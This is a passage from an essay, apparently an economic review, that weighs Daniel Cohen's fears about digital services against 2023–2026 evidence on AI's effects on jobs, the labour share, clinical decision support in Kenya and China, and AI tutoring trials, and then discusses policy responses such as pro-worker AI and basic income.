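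Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) reached a less alarming result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and late 2024, and linked the answers to official records. The workers came from 11 occupations, including teachers, office clerks and software developers. People who used chatbots had the same earnings and hours as those who didn't, and the economists ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, but their pay rose by only 3–7% of the value of that gain. For someone earning €40,000 a year, the time saved is worth €1,200, of which she receives €36 to €84.

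Both results can be true, because the Danish comparison follows people who had jobs and would miss a graduate whom nobody hired. The Danish data stop in 2024 and the American data in 2025, before companies had today's far more capable agents. Neither study found that mid-career office workers, the people Cohen feared for most, had lost ground by then. The American losses are among beginners, some of them in well-paid professions, who are missing out on the entry-level jobs that start a career. That is closer to Cohen's point about prospects than to his forecast about the middle of the pay scale.

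National figures don't show mass replacement either. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring stalled and payrolls fell slightly, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). A low rate is compatible with much of what Cohen described, since a graduate who takes a warehouse job counts as employed.

The labour share, the part of national income that employees receive as wages and benefits, looks worse. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that it was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share can fall even when pay rises. If income grows from 100 to 110 and pay from 51 to 54.6, employees earn 7% more but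 their share drops below half.

### What had happened before AI

Most of the fall in the American labour share came before chatbots were in use, much of it in the 2000s. In his 2019 preface, Cohen linked the decline in many rich countries to "superstar" firms, which sell a great deal with few employees, and to competition through global supply chains. France had largely escaped the decline, though this depends on the starting year and the treatment of housing income. AI may explain some of the latest drop, since it brings in large sales for companies with fairly small payrolls, but nobody has yet separated this effect from an ordinary rise in profits.

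In the janitor's case, the dates show more clearly that generative AI was not the cause. Song and colleagues' data end in 2013, and the cleaner at Apple was already working for a contractor in 2017. Older digital technology did play a part because, as Baudelot notes, cheaper communication made it practical to move work outside the company. Generative AI can't clean floors, so for now it is more likely to affect her through competition from graduates who can't find office jobs and apply for hers instead.

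## Care, teaching and what Cohen proposed

Janitors lost their place in a community when their work was outsourced, and Cohen feared that patients and pupils would lose something similar through digital services. He thought services could keep growing only if people spent less time together. More growth, he told ProMarket, "means cost cutting, which means giving up on humanistic values".

He had in mind the values of Fourastié's service society, where "time spent with others will be the true unit". This is also why he thought productivity was a poor measure of a relationship. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, but when people value the hours themselves, the hours are also the output. If a care worker's employer cuts her weekly visit to a lonely widower from an hour to half an hour, she can see twice as many people and looks twice as productive, but each person gets half as much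 company and the total hasn't changed.

Few services are as pure as that. A man with a broken wrist wants it set and would be glad to leave after ten minutes. Even the widower may not care for the part of the visit that the care worker spends filling in forms. So Cohen's trade-off depends on which minutes the software saves and how the employer uses them.

According to Neil Jordan's review, Cohen warned in *Homo numericus* of a "major risk of losing social links" and wrote that too much time on screens makes it harder for young children to form relationships. If software treats a patient using her data, she might get sound advice without anyone having listened to her. Baudelot adds that employees would have no idle moments left at work, because companies could raise productivity only by making them work harder.

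Much of Cohen's evidence concerned phones and social networks. Baudelot mentions surveys of young Americans who spent six hours a day on a device and were more tolerant than earlier generations but less happy. A social network makes money by keeping people on the screen, whereas a school that buys a maths program wants its pupils to finish, so these surveys are weak grounds for expecting harm from a digital tutor or doctor. Baudelot notes that Cohen also listed the benefits of digital technology in health care and education.

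### People who have no doctor or tutor

Cohen's trade-off assumes that people have some human contact to give up. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Kenyan patients often see a clinical officer instead, who has a three-year diploma and may have no senior colleague to ask. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an AI adviser for clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. It checked their notes during the visit, warned them of possible mistakes, and cost four US cents per patient. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that an officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her find a baby's heart defect. Otherwise, she said, the child "would have just gone home".

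Good tutors are scarce even in rich countries. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average gain from human tutoring at about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about 12 others. But intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars a year per pupil, so most pupils who need it go without. Software might reach these pupils. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial with 759 secondary pupils in Nigeria in which those who practised English with a chatbot gained 0.24 standard deviations on tests they took without it.

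*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school, and found equivalent learning gains. But it counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations, a margin nearly as large as the average benefit of human tutoring.

Software could also increase human contact where there are enough staff. A doctor who already knows a patient's history can spend the visit on the patient's worries, and a teacher with less marking has more time for quiet children. If so, Cohen had the trade-off backwards, because machines would take over the impersonal part of the job and leave staff more time for patients and pupils.

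### Three minutes with the doctor

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two teaching hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot before the consultation, with or without help from staff, or to go straight to the doctor. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report suggesting possible diagnoses and tests. Doctors read the report in about 15 seconds. Patients who had used the chatbot on their own spent an average of 3.14 minutes with the doctor, compared with 4.41 for those who hadn't used it.

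Patients who used the chatbot rated the doctor's attentiveness at 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.36 in the group without it, and found it easier to communicate. By Cohen's reasoning, they should have felt worse treated. They knew which group they were in, so some of the difference may be due to novelty, or to the relief of having already told the whole story once. High-income patients and those in children's departments reported no significant difference in attentiveness. The result may also not carry over to countries where a visit lasts 20 minutes, because a doctor with only four minutes probably spends most of them on questions that a chatbot can ask.

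Most of the time saved seems to have gone to other patients. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, 15% more than similar doctors outside it. At most two-thirds of their patients had used the chatbot, which would have freed enough time for about 19% more patients at best. Tao and colleagues matched the two sets of doctors by specialty, shift and rank but didn't assign them at random, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between patients. If it is right, the hospitals used the time saved to see more patients, as Cohen expected, but patients didn't seem to mind.

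In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues randomly gave the software to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. It saved no time, since the typical visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it, and patients were equally satisfied. Officers with the software wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, though the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least with a model of the GPT-4 generation.

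That is disappointing, because an earlier study of a nearly identical tool at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Part of the explanation may be that most patients at such clinics get better anyway, and part may be that the officers often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most urgent warnings and judged 92% safe or mostly safe, but the officers had fully followed only about a fifth. The trial offers only limited support for the hope of reaching more people, since every patient in it had already reached a clinic and a clinician.

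### Tutors that pupils don't ask

The evidence from universities is more favourable. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools, which included coaches that reply with questions, unlimited exam practice and role-play with simulated clients. Randomly chosen classes started at once and the rest a term later. They compared the two groups' changes in exam results since earlier years, using only exams that students took without AI. The tools raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and 0.32 when each student did. The margins of error were wide (0.02 to 0.51 for the first figure). Satisfaction and engagement did not change significantly.

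Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design the tools. Their trial can't establish this, because it had no comparison group using tools designed by someone else. Most of the instructors also made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer, which may matter more. In an earlier trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of 839 Turkish high-school pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 for maths practice. Those pupils solved more practice problems but did worse in an exam taken without it, while pupils whose version withheld direct answers avoided this harm.

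About a quarter of the instructors in the university trial noticed that students had changed how they used human help, and one said that fewer came to office hours. One student was pleased not to have to go to office hours for "every single minuscule question". Few people will miss those visits, although a student who comes with a small question sometimes stays to ask a bigger one. The better exam results may not mean that teaching became more productive in Cohen's sense, because Li and colleagues measured learning but not the instructors' hours. The instructors also had to spend time designing the tools and repeatedly rewriting their prompts.

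Oreopoulos and Low spent two years studying a harder case, younger pupils who were already behind, in remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen grades, pupils practised on the Khan Academy website with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints but not answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as would be expected from the same exercises without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

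A child who is lost often doesn't know what to ask. A good teacher notices that the child is stuck and walks over, and this is a large part of the relationship Cohen wanted to protect. Software may get better at noticing, and in 2026 Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to start by itself during practice. Human encouragement doesn't always help either. In an experiment that Oreopoulos and Low cite, human tutors persuaded pupils to use a reading program more, but their reading didn't improve.

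Khanmigo and the exercises cost about $15 per pupil per year. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, each tenth of a standard deviation costs $1,000 from a tutor and roughly $20 from the software. But a school can't match the tutor's effect by buying four times as much software, because pupils don't use all of what they already have. The pupils also worked in small groups led by a teacher the school was already paying, so the $15 paid for a supplement to human teaching.

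### Who should control the software

In his 2018 book, Cohen wanted to hand control back to public institutions, including hospitals and schools. The Chinese trial offers some support for involving the people who do the work. Patients, nurses and doctors helped to design the chatbot, and Tao and colleagues used simulated patients to compare it with a version trained further on recordings of local consultations. Experts rated the original's diagnoses at 4.67 out of 5 and the retrained version's at 2.47. The retrained version reproduced the habits of rushed doctors, including their unfriendly tone and a tendency to skip tests. Staff evidently know more about good care than they have time to practise. The trial doesn't show that a hospital would write better software than a company, and the chatbot's underlying model came from OpenAI.

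According to Baudelot, Cohen also proposed in the book that governments supervise the technology giants more closely, create public databases on important subjects, make algorithms more transparent and oppose the sale of personal data. He suggested days without phones or computers, training to bring young people back to reading, and a universal income. Baudelot thinks these measures are needed but hard to carry out and probably insufficient.

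He is right that some of them would be hard to carry out. A doctor who could read all of a language model's billions of internal settings would still not know when to trust its advice. She would learn more from a review like the one Agweyu and colleagues organized, in which experts checked the warnings one by one. When Baudelot called the proposals insufficient, he wanted a larger debate among citizens about what they truly need, which no rule about data can settle. A day without phones would be easy to organize, but it would not relieve the hospital's shortage of nurses.

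### Smaller companies and a basic income

Cohen told ProMarket in 2021 that he would have stopped Facebook from buying Instagram and would make Microsoft separate its software from its hardware. He considered the power of these companies more a cultural problem than an economic one, and it scared him that people on social networks had begun to behave like members of sects.

Splitting companies can also destroy the economies of scale that make digital services cheap. The imaginary health program from earlier cost €10 million to build and €1 for each patient, or €11 per patient for a company with a million patients. Ten companies with 100,000 patients each would have to spend €101 per patient, far more than the nurse's €40. But if €9 million of the building cost went on collecting medical data, and a public body paid once for a database that all ten could use, each company would need to spend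 only €1 million on the rest. The total, including the public share, would then be €20 per patient. Breaking up companies therefore makes more sense with public databases than without them.

In the 2018 book, Cohen supported a universal income as protection against the probable loss of millions of jobs. He still supported it in the ProMarket interview but didn't want people to think it was "a solution to the problem". He wanted someone who had lost a job to have time to decide whether to take the next one or wait for something better.

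Such an income would strengthen the janitor's position, since her contractor would have to offer enough to make the job worth taking. It would also strengthen the position of care workers, making their visits to the widower more expensive and giving his care provider another reason to buy software. But it could also let his daughter work fewer hours and visit him herself. Her visits wouldn't count toward national income, but they are closer to what Fourastié hoped for than anything the care provider could buy.

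### Institutions people can trust

By the time he wrote *Homo numericus*, Cohen put more weight on institutions. He called unions essential and wrote that the "gig economy" must come under social welfare law. He hoped that universities, hospitals, new kinds of unions and a better press could "help to reinvent institutions that people can trust". He saw academic life, with its weak hierarchies and the right to question anyone, as something of a model.

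Jordan accepts the principles but finds the means of restoring respect for institutions "largely unexplained". Cohen gave one example, in which press regulators would rank news providers by reliability. Jordan objects that the criteria would be contentious and would probably reflect one group's outlook. He adds that some people blame the institutions themselves for division and censorship. This is a strong objection to the ranking, since people who distrust official bodies are unlikely to trust an official list.

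This objection is weaker against the proposal on gig work, where legislators have a fairly clear idea of what to do. A 2024 European Union directive requires member states, by 2 December 2026, to presume in law that a platform's workers are employees if the platform controls their work. Couriers may get sick pay as a result, even if they don't come to trust anyone. Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems that manage them, a modest version of the transparency Cohen asked for in 2018.

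### Steering the technology

Most of Cohen's proposals are rules for living with digital technology. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) instead want to change what companies build. They call technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their view, only technology that creates new tasks is certain to qualify. A tool that lets beginners do an expert's job may help customers and beginners but lower the expert's pay, as ride-hailing apps did to taxi drivers.

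Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant for teachers that uses short quizzes and live images from the classroom to work out what each pupil finds difficult. It then suggests how to group the class and what to teach each group, though the teacher is free to disagree. They think schools that used it might want to hire more teachers, the opposite of Cohen's example of a doctor with a thousand clients. Cohen would probably have preferred the extra teachers to the camera. AI that is good for workers can still turn the people they serve into data. More teachers per pupil would also make schooling more expensive, so the cost disease would remain.

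Cohen thought a need for growth pushed societies towards automation, while Acemoglu and colleagues blame companies' incentives, past choices and an ideology among AI researchers that prizes machines able to outdo people at everything. Governments can influence those incentives. The nine policy directions that Acemoglu and colleagues consider include investment in health care and education, tax reform, more competition and a stronger voice for workers. These directions overlap a good deal with Cohen's lists.

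The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that after reading their paper he still doesn't know what the term means. One of their comparisons supports his objection. They praise an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, and they criticize the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. Yet they guess that the technology is much the same, and write that the difference is one of intention. A tax official would find it very hard to subsidize an intention, but she could make support depend on how an employer uses the tool.

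Acemoglu also signed a short statement that Erik Brynjolfsson and three other researchers organized in July 2026. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it at its release. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The signatories say AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI toward complementing people. They name no particular policy, so Jordan's complaint about Cohen applies even more to them. They address jobs and living standards but not the time people spend together.

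John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution answered that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, had argued in the announcement that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Cochrane's example also supports him less than it seems to. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited how long children could work in textile mills, and Parliament passed it without designing the steam engine or knowing everything steam power would lead to. Cohen's proposal on gig work is a rule of this kind.

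Governments can't stay out of decisions about AI in health care and schooling, even if they agree with Cochrane, because they pay for most of both in most rich countries. They have to choose which software to buy and how many staff to keep. A health minister who bought the Chinese chatbot would also have to decide whether doctors should spend the minute it saves on the same patient or the next one.
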